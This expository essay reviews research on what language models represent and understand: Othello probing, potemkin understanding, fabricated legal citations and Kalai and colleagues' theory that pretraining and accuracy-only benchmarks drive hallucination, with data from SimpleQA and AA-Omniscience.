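The best-known example is the Othello model on which Coelho Mollo and Millière base part of their argument. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million sequences of legal moves. It received only a code for each square played, never the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a model trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

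Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. At the most informative layer, a non-linear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained model, so most of the information came from training. To test whether the model used this information, they altered the activations until the probe predicted a different disc on one square. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

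Linear probes did badly in that experiment, with error rates of at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the activations recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes worked when the squares were labelled this way, and adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change the model's representation of the board.

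More recent work has found this in other models too. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single models on two versions of the game at once. In one experiment, the two versions had the same rules but different codes for the squares, so each square had two unrelated tokens, like the words in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The model's representations of the two boards at first seemed unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is identical. But the model had learned a single board structure for both sets of tokens, since a rotation to line up the representations raised their similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors given the same treatment.

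Other evidence comes from models trained on ordinary text. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used linear probes to read latitudes, longitudes and dates from the activations of Llama-2 models as they processed names. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared text-only models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. The arrangement of colours in the models partly matched their arrangement in CIELAB, and the match was closer in larger models. A model that has never processed an image can therefore learn from text that orange is closer to red than to blue.

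Later studies of colour suggest that this result is more limited. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) tested a wider range of colour descriptions and found low alignment, which fell further as the descriptions became more subjective. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that alignment often peaks in a model's middle layers and then collapses towards the output. Alignment was strongest for descriptions that contained a basic colour term and weaker for figurative names. The paper suggests that alignment collapses because later layers specialise in choosing the next word, for which similarity between colours matters less.

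### Accurate predictions without the underlying rule

A model can also make accurate predictions while tracking less of the world than its accuracy suggests. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained models a little further training on a new task. In the Othello version, the correct answer depended only on the board position. A model that relies on the board position should give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

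A Transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on this test, where 1 is perfect. One with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.708, so learning to predict legal moves had not helped. Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to treat different positions alike when the same moves were legal in both. This makes sense because a model trained only to predict legal moves can ignore any difference between boards that doesn't change which moves are legal.

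Vafa and colleagues found a larger gap with planets. A model trained on simulated orbits predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its answers. The search did not recover Newton's law, in which the force depends on the two masses and the square of the distance between them. It produced nonsensical formulas that changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

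In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring intervals were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

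The result then depended on how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account of planetary motion. With only two, they encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly, as in Newton's. The model with the longer history made better predictions, so accuracy alone would not have shown which model represented the force. This reply shows that a probe can read the force from the activations, but it does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who had asked whether a model would apply the right law in a new task.

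### Information that is present but not used

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board very accurately in the last few layers of an Othello model, but altering the board representation there had no effect on the chosen move. Alterations changed the move mainly in the middle layers and early in the game.

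In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when models had to learn a new structure from their prompts. They placed 16 unrelated words on an imaginary four-by-four grid and gave models a long string of words, each next to the previous one on the grid. As the string grew, the models' activations for neighbouring words became more similar, until they matched the grid's layout. They then added examples of a rule to the prompt, such as "city" leading to the word two squares below it, and asked the models to apply it to another word.

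The open models tested reached only about 40% accuracy on this grid. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some exceeded 75%. The models could therefore often work out the rule but had trouble applying it to a grid already present in their activations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models may do better. The activations of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are not public, so nobody outside the companies can check whether these models encoded the grid.

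Solved examples can narrow the gap. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete solved examples before the question, each with the words in different places. Accuracy improved in all three Qwen3 models in their main experiments. Probes recovered the grid equally well with and without the examples, so the models had not simply built a better representation of it. But erasing the grid from the activations did more damage when the examples were present, which suggests the models were relying on it more. Matsutani and colleagues caution that shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the possible answers, also account for part of the improvement.

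*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed the same distinction through training, using copies of six Pythia models saved at eight stages. After only 1,000 training steps, a probe could read the information almost perfectly at every model size. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found made no detectable difference to the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. This is weaker evidence than the grid experiments because the push affected only one layer and one direction, so the models may have used the same information in another form.

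These experiments may help explain why, as Calderon and colleagues found, a model can supply a fact in one setting and miss it in another. They also limit what we can conclude about a model's answers from finding a map of cities inside it. If a probe can read Sydney's location from a model's activations, the model has information it could use to answer a question about Sydney, but it may still answer wrongly.

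### Images and invented objects

Images connect a model to the world and help it answer questions about what they show, since they supply evidence that the text does not. But vision-language models, which take both images and text, still describe objects that are not there. For example, a model might mention a fork beside a plate because the two often appear together. A common measure called CHAIR compares the objects mentioned in a description with those known to be in the picture and counts the ones the model invented.

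The causes of fabrication are only partly clear. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 200 fabrications that attributed about 16% to errors in perception and 20% to reasoning that drifted from the evidence, with both present in about 10%. Even if these groups do not overlap, more than half of the cases fitted neither explanation.

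*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer were less accurate on general tests of vision, and fabricated more, than comparable models without reasoning. This held across several training methods and model sizes. The reasoning models also gave less attention to the image, and their attention to it fell further as the reasoning grew longer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models attend less to images than the models they were built from.

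*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found that fabrications were about five times as common in parts of the reasoning where the model followed associations instead of describing the picture. While writing the final answer, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image and far more to its own reasoning, so an object invented in the reasoning could easily reappear in the answer. Consistent with this, *Seeing Through the Chain* found that reasoning without fabrications almost always led to an answer without them.

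Low attention to the image can be harmless, since the model's reasoning may already contain what it needs. It becomes a problem when that reasoning misdescribes the image and nothing prompts the model to check. Most of this evidence is also correlational. A more direct test would be to change how much information flows from the image during the reasoning, as Wu and colleagues did when they zeroed attention heads, and count the objects the model invents.

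A model that described every image perfectly could still fabricate claims about things the image does not show. A photograph of the Sydney Harbour Bridge shows that the bridge has an arch, but not that it opened in 1932. A test of questions about images, such as the one in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, therefore cannot replace a test of factual recall.

### Robots and the SayCan rule

A robot can test some of what a model says by acting on it. An early attempt to take advantage of this was SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022. A language model on its own may propose a sensible step that the robot cannot carry out. SayCan gave the robot a fixed list of skills and multiplied two estimates for each one:

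score = (how useful the skill is for the instruction) × (how likely it is to succeed now)

The language model supplied the estimate of usefulness. The estimate of success came from a separate component that had learned from the robot's experience and used its current camera image. Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
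|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vacuum cleaner | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

SayCan multiplies the language model's score for each skill by the robot's chance of success, so a very low chance can rule out a skill even if the language model scores it highly. For example, the language model scores using a vacuum cleaner above picking up a sponge, but the robot has almost no chance of using a vacuum cleaner, so it picks up the sponge. SayCan then adds this step to the text and scores the skills again to choose the next one.

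The rule makes plans more realistic without changing what the language model says about anything else. If someone asked the same model who invented the vacuum cleaner, the robot's estimates wouldn't affect the answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière object to SayCan as a route to reference for the same reason.

Newer systems no longer keep the two parts separate. Vision-language-action models, such as Gemini Robotics and the π-series, produce movements directly, so there is no list of skills to score. Training on the robot's actions may well make such a model more accurate about whether a cup will fit on a shelf. It is unlikely to help with most facts people ask chatbots about, because a robot cannot learn a court's ruling or the date of a battle by handling objects. Robot tests usually measure whether the machine completed a task, so a high score would not show that the model fabricates fewer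 claims.

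## Applying an abstract concept to concrete cases

People who can define a conflict of interest may still fail to notice one, as when a referee officiates her own son's match. Language models can fail in a stranger way, by defining a concept correctly, misapplying it, and then identifying the mistake when asked.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. When asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, GPT-4o correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then had to fill in the last word of the third line of a short poem. The word had to rhyme with "out", which ended the first line, but GPT-4o gave "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it indicated that they do not.

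The model could state the rule and judge the rhyme, but it did not combine the two when it chose the word. It may have chosen "soft" because the word suits a line about a cat and sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", which end the second and fourth lines.

### Classifying, generating and editing examples

Mancoridis and colleagues tested three ways of using a concept. The table uses invented examples to show what each involves for the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something just because of what one has already spent on it.

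| Task | What the model receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | "Tom hates his evening course but won't quit, because he has paid the fee." Is this the sunk cost fallacy? | Yes |
| Classify | "Ann hates her expensive evening course but won't quit, because her employer requires the certificate." Is this the sunk cost fallacy? | No |
| Generate | A request for an example about a hobby | A story in which past spending is the reason for continuing |
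| Edit | Ann's story, and a request to turn it into an example | A change that makes the fee her reason for staying |

The question about Ann is harder than the one about Tom. A model may reproduce the definition and still answer "yes", since an expensive course and a reluctant student are typical of sunk cost stories. To answer correctly, it has to account for Ann's good reason to continue.

The study covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 11 psychological biases, and nine concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They counted a model's errors only for concepts it had defined correctly, so that not knowing a term could not explain an error.

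The researchers wrote some of the literary test examples and took others from recent poetry competitions. Economics PhD students supplied the game theory cases. For the biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as the correct answer.

| Task | Wrong answers after a correct definition | Best model | Worst model |
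|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | About 28% | DeepSeek-R1, about 24% | Qwen2-VL, 33% |
| Generate | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23% | Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Edit | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29% | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures "potemkins", after Potemkin villages, which were said to be façades with nothing behind them. Their published "potemkin rate" for classification is 0.55, about twice the share of wrong answers. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so they doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 equal to chance. They did not double the other two rates.

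Results varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when it generated examples of biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to generate a game. Each of these results is based on about ten answers. The game theory tasks also had extra conditions, such as a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of outcomes of a certain kind, so a model could understand the concept and still lose track of the numbers.

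### Why an exam for people may not suit a model

An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few are enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one or two questions will expose it.

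They express this mathematically. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each text in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F_h* is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A "keystone" is a smallest possible set of questions, *S*, that only the correct human interpretation can get entirely right:

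if *f* ∈ *F_h* and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in *S* correctly but its interpretation differs from *f\** elsewhere. This is possible only if the model's interpretation lies outside *F_h*. In one example that Mancoridis and colleagues collected, GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. It then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2, although any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

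If models can err in ways that people do not, a high mark in an economics exam is weaker evidence about a model than about a student. The mark still predicts how the model will do on similar exam questions. We would normally also infer from a student's mark that the student can recognise a dominant strategy in a real negotiation, but a model's mark does not show that the model can.

Asking a model for more than a definition helps, but most of the problem remains. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a longer exam by also requiring up to four correct classifications before crediting a model with passing the keystone. They then measured how often it answered ten further questions about the concept correctly. This score rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications.

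### Objections to the Potemkin study

The assumption about people is open to doubt. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students often memorise definitions and standard problems without being able to apply them. The study also had no human comparison group. Its authors gave examples of errors they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but these do not show how often people would fail the same tests. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, and still sees the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

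The post also criticises the use of Reddit posts. Whether an anonymous writer shows "naive cynicism" is partly a judgement, and a model that disagreed with two of the three psychologists was marked wrong. This may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 41% of the bias examples but only 9% of the game theory examples, where the answers follow from the payoffs.

A wrong answer can also be a slip rather than a misunderstanding. The formal definition ignores this difference and treats any wrong answer as proof that the model's interpretation is incorrect. By that standard, a poet who miscounts a syllable once does not understand haiku. Before calling an error a misunderstanding, one would want to see it recur when the question is repeated or reworded.

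A second experiment partly addresses this by testing whether models are consistent. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own text was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, in fewer than 2%. The test doesn't require psychologists or a human comparison, but a model that is consistently wrong will pass it.

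In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Their grades were wrong or inconsistent with the intended answer about 31% of the time. In one example, person A's father and person B's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. A Claude model correctly answered that A and B were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as a failure of understanding because a grader who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. However, a single arithmetic slip in answering or grading would produce the same result.

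### Evidence from newer models

The models in the Potemkin study are now well behind the best available. Tests published in 2026 have looked for similar gaps in other tasks, so their rates are not directly comparable with the study's.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer care. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. Qwen 3.6-Plus, one of the most cautious models, had the highest rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, but mainly because it was more willing to commit to an action, often the wrong one, so a low rate does not necessarily indicate good judgement. A model that mentioned the correct treatment may also have been listing options without having concluded that the treatment was right.

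The gap was much larger in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tested two small OpenAI models on a problem in which competing firms choose where to locate. In one set of tasks, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but acted correctly only once in 135 attempts. The newer GPT-5-mini acted correctly in up to 25.9% of attempts, depending on how the task was set up.

In the best of these set-ups, GPT-5-mini also described a correct strategy 25.9% of the time, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. But its table still lists a gap of 14.8%. The totals can be equal despite such a gap if the model describes the right strategy in some attempts and follows it in others.

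Models can also fail on definitions, even though they did well on them in the Potemkin study. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to spot altered definitions. All of the models missed 69 of them. One originally defined a "conversational" system as one where the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialogue. The altered version left out "between the user and the system", so it still sounds reasonable but doesn't specify who is interacting with whom.

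A model may also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when the answer was improbable, although the decoding rule was the same. A standard definition is highly probable text, whereas applying it to a new case often requires a sentence nobody has written before.

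### Invented cases in court

Asking a model for a real example of a concept is risky because training gives the model many chances to learn the concept and few to learn the details of any one example. For instance, the rule that a court may dismiss a claim filed too late appears in many textbooks and judgments. The name, date and page number of one decision that applied the rule may appear in only a handful of documents, or in none that the model trained on.

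The model will have learned what citations look like because they follow a standard format. It can put together two plausible party names, a court and a year without recalling any real decision. It can invent the authors and title of a scientific paper, or the name of a software package, in the same way. The request adds to the risk by implying that a suitable example exists. For example, a lawyer may ask for a precedent that supports a weak argument when there is no such precedent.

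The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely for standing by the cases after they had been challenged.

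Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, began his database of such incidents in 2025. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Langham (2026) reported that the yearly count in the United States rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025, and had reached 668 by late July 2026.

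The worldwide count has since begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, but lawyers may also have become more careful, and the recent figures could still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

The count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings were prepared using AI. It also leaves out fabrications that no judge noticed. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

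AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of the people caught had used chatbots. But someone who only meant to search the web can also come across an invented case. In November 2026 the *Guardian*, quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a case that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

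### Supplying the model with cases

Putting worked examples in the prompt, often called few-shot prompting, can help a model apply a concept. The prompt might contain five short stories, each with a label and a sentence explaining why it is or isn't a case of the sunk cost fallacy, followed by a sixth story without a label. The model then labels and explains the sixth story in the same form. Examples like Ann's are especially useful because they show where the concept stops applying.

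Solved examples also helped in Matsutani and colleagues' grid experiment, but partly through shortcuts. A fair test should therefore include new cases where relying on a superficial resemblance to the examples leads to the wrong answer.

Written instructions are an alternative, but they leave the model to work out how a general rule applies. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) gave two models the same tested procedures for solving scientific problems. On problems set aside for the final test, the larger model, with 27 billion weights, improved from 3.3% to 13.3%, while the smaller model, with 9 billion, gained much less. The procedures evidently contained useful information, but the smaller model could not reliably use it to solve the problems. The experiment did not test whether worked examples would have helped the smaller model more.

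A user who has no examples can ask the model to supply them, a method known as analogical prompting. The prompt contains the problem and an instruction to recall and solve a few similar problems first. The model then uses those worked examples to answer the original question. Any mistake in them can carry over into the answer. In the Potemkin study, 40% of the examples that models generated were wrong, although newer models probably do better.

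How much it matters that an example is real depends on the task. A made-up math problem can be as instructive as a real one if its solution is correct, but an invented legal precedent is worthless however well it illustrates the rule.

When an example has to be real, retrieval-augmented generation can supply the closest past cases, so the model doesn't have to recall citations. Given a lawyer's question and the text of several decisions, the model applies the decisions to the new facts and cites them. It still has to judge whether each earlier case resembles the new one in the respects that matter, and models in the Potemkin study often got this kind of classification wrong. Legal research products that work this way have had hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which cites tests published in 2025.

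### Checking a concrete example

A concrete example can also expose an error that a general statement would hide. A reader can hardly disprove a model's statement that courts sometimes allow late claims in exceptional circumstances. But if the model names a decision, anyone with access to a legal database can look for it. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that wholly invented cases are the easiest AI errors to catch with checking tools.

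Checking what a real case says takes longer than checking that it exists. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. A search for the case's name will not reveal these errors, so someone has to read the decision.

Examples can also test definitions. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) has a model describe a realistic situation that a definition would misclassify, then repair the definition without merely listing exceptions. Suppose a model defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which someone stands to make money from a decision they control. This definition would miss the conflict of interest of a referee at her son's match, because she earns nothing extra if he wins.

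## Why models fabricate claims

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training makes a model produce plausible falsehoods about facts it had no way to learn. They say post-training fails to stop this because most tests of language models reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

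### Generating a true statement and recognising one

The argument about pre-training concerns base models, which have had no post-training. Kalai and colleagues compare generating a statement with classifying one as "valid" or "error", a test they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are true statements, sampled as often as they occur in the kind of text used for training. The other half are plausible false statements picked at random. Any language model can be used as the classifier. A statement is labelled "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and "error" otherwise.

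A model that does badly on this test must also generate errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on the Is-It-Valid test.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, which include "I don't know".
- |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The threshold for "valid" is 1/|E|.
- δ compares two totals for the statements above the threshold: the probability the model gives them and their probability in the text it learns from. It is the difference between the two.

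Suppose a model must state a person's birthday that was missing from its training data, and suppose for now that it cannot abstain. One date is valid and 364 are false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. The only date it mislabels is the true one, but that date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

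The proof considers the two ways to fail the test. If a false statement is above the threshold, the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test, which is where the 2 comes from. If true statements are below the threshold, a small δ means the model gives everything below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. Each true statement there can account for at most 1/|E| of that total, so most of the rest must go to false ones.

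A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ. If the training text gave the birthday 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time, δ would be 0.9. Pre-training discourages such a gap because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. A base model therefore learns to give answers about as often as its training text does, even when it lacks the knowledge to get them right.

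Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that fabrication is inevitable. A program could answer questions from a fixed list of questions and answers, use a calculator for arithmetic, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never fabricate. Post-training can also move a language model away from the probabilities in its training text.

### Facts that appear only once

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not encountered. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples.

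The idea comes from Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people missing from the data. A base model should therefore get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. These errors may concern the missing people rather than those who appear once, whose birthdays the model could memorise.

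The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for a million. For 10,000 examples the right-hand side is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee any errors.

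The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions have the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. They also assume that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. That last assumption is reasonable for birthdays but less so for birthplaces, since a person's name is often a clue to where they were born.

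Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of their bounds weakens as the training corpus grows and eventually guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala avoided this only by adding an assumption about how regular the probabilities are. The newer theorem gets stronger with more data, but it assumes that answers are random. The theorem is better at explaining why base models fabricate birthdays than at predicting how often a real model will do so.

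Fabricated references are harder to explain this way. Kalai and colleagues note that a published work usually appears in many places, such as catalogues, CVs and other works' bibliographies. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so these fabrications are consistent with it, but they need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same explanation may apply to the court decisions that chatbots invent.

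A model can also answer wrongly when it has the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked models to choose. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. A model may choose Einstein because text about special relativity often mentions him. When the models had only the two names to choose from, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many of these errors, the model had answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. Hu and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, but Fan and colleagues' definition would exclude them as faulty reasoning.

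### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of tests discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing fabrications.

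They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A correct answer still earns one point and abstaining earns none. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 60% confident, the rule works out as follows:

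| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school and university entrance exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They also want established tests to adopt this rule, because developers give less attention to specialised tests of hallucination.

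Kalai and colleagues showed how much instructions matter by giving two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
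| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Under the ordinary prompt, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. It answered about another 62% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only about six percentage points. Fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses was right, so it had been sensible to abstain on most of those questions.

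Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated the scoring rule and the rule deducted one point for each error, the method raised all four scores.

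The four models abstained more often as the stated penalty for errors rose, but still not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the double-checking method, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad. It does not show how much of today's fabrication comes from such scores, because nobody trained one model under each scoring rule and compared the results. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model that abstains well when a test states the penalty for wrong answers may therefore still misjudge when to abstain on an ordinary question.

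### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test that penalises wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced it in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. One question, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, asks when the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but does not state a penalty.

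The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The firm reported these rates in autumn 2026. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

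| Model | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

The 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. A model can know more than another, give fewer wrong answers and still have a higher rate, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

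| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12/20 = 60% | 68 |
| Model B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 15/60 = 25% | 25 |

Model A gives fewer wrong answers overall, but when it lacks the answer to a question, it guesses more than half the time. A user who asks about obscure subjects will mostly get these guesses and may be better off with Model B.

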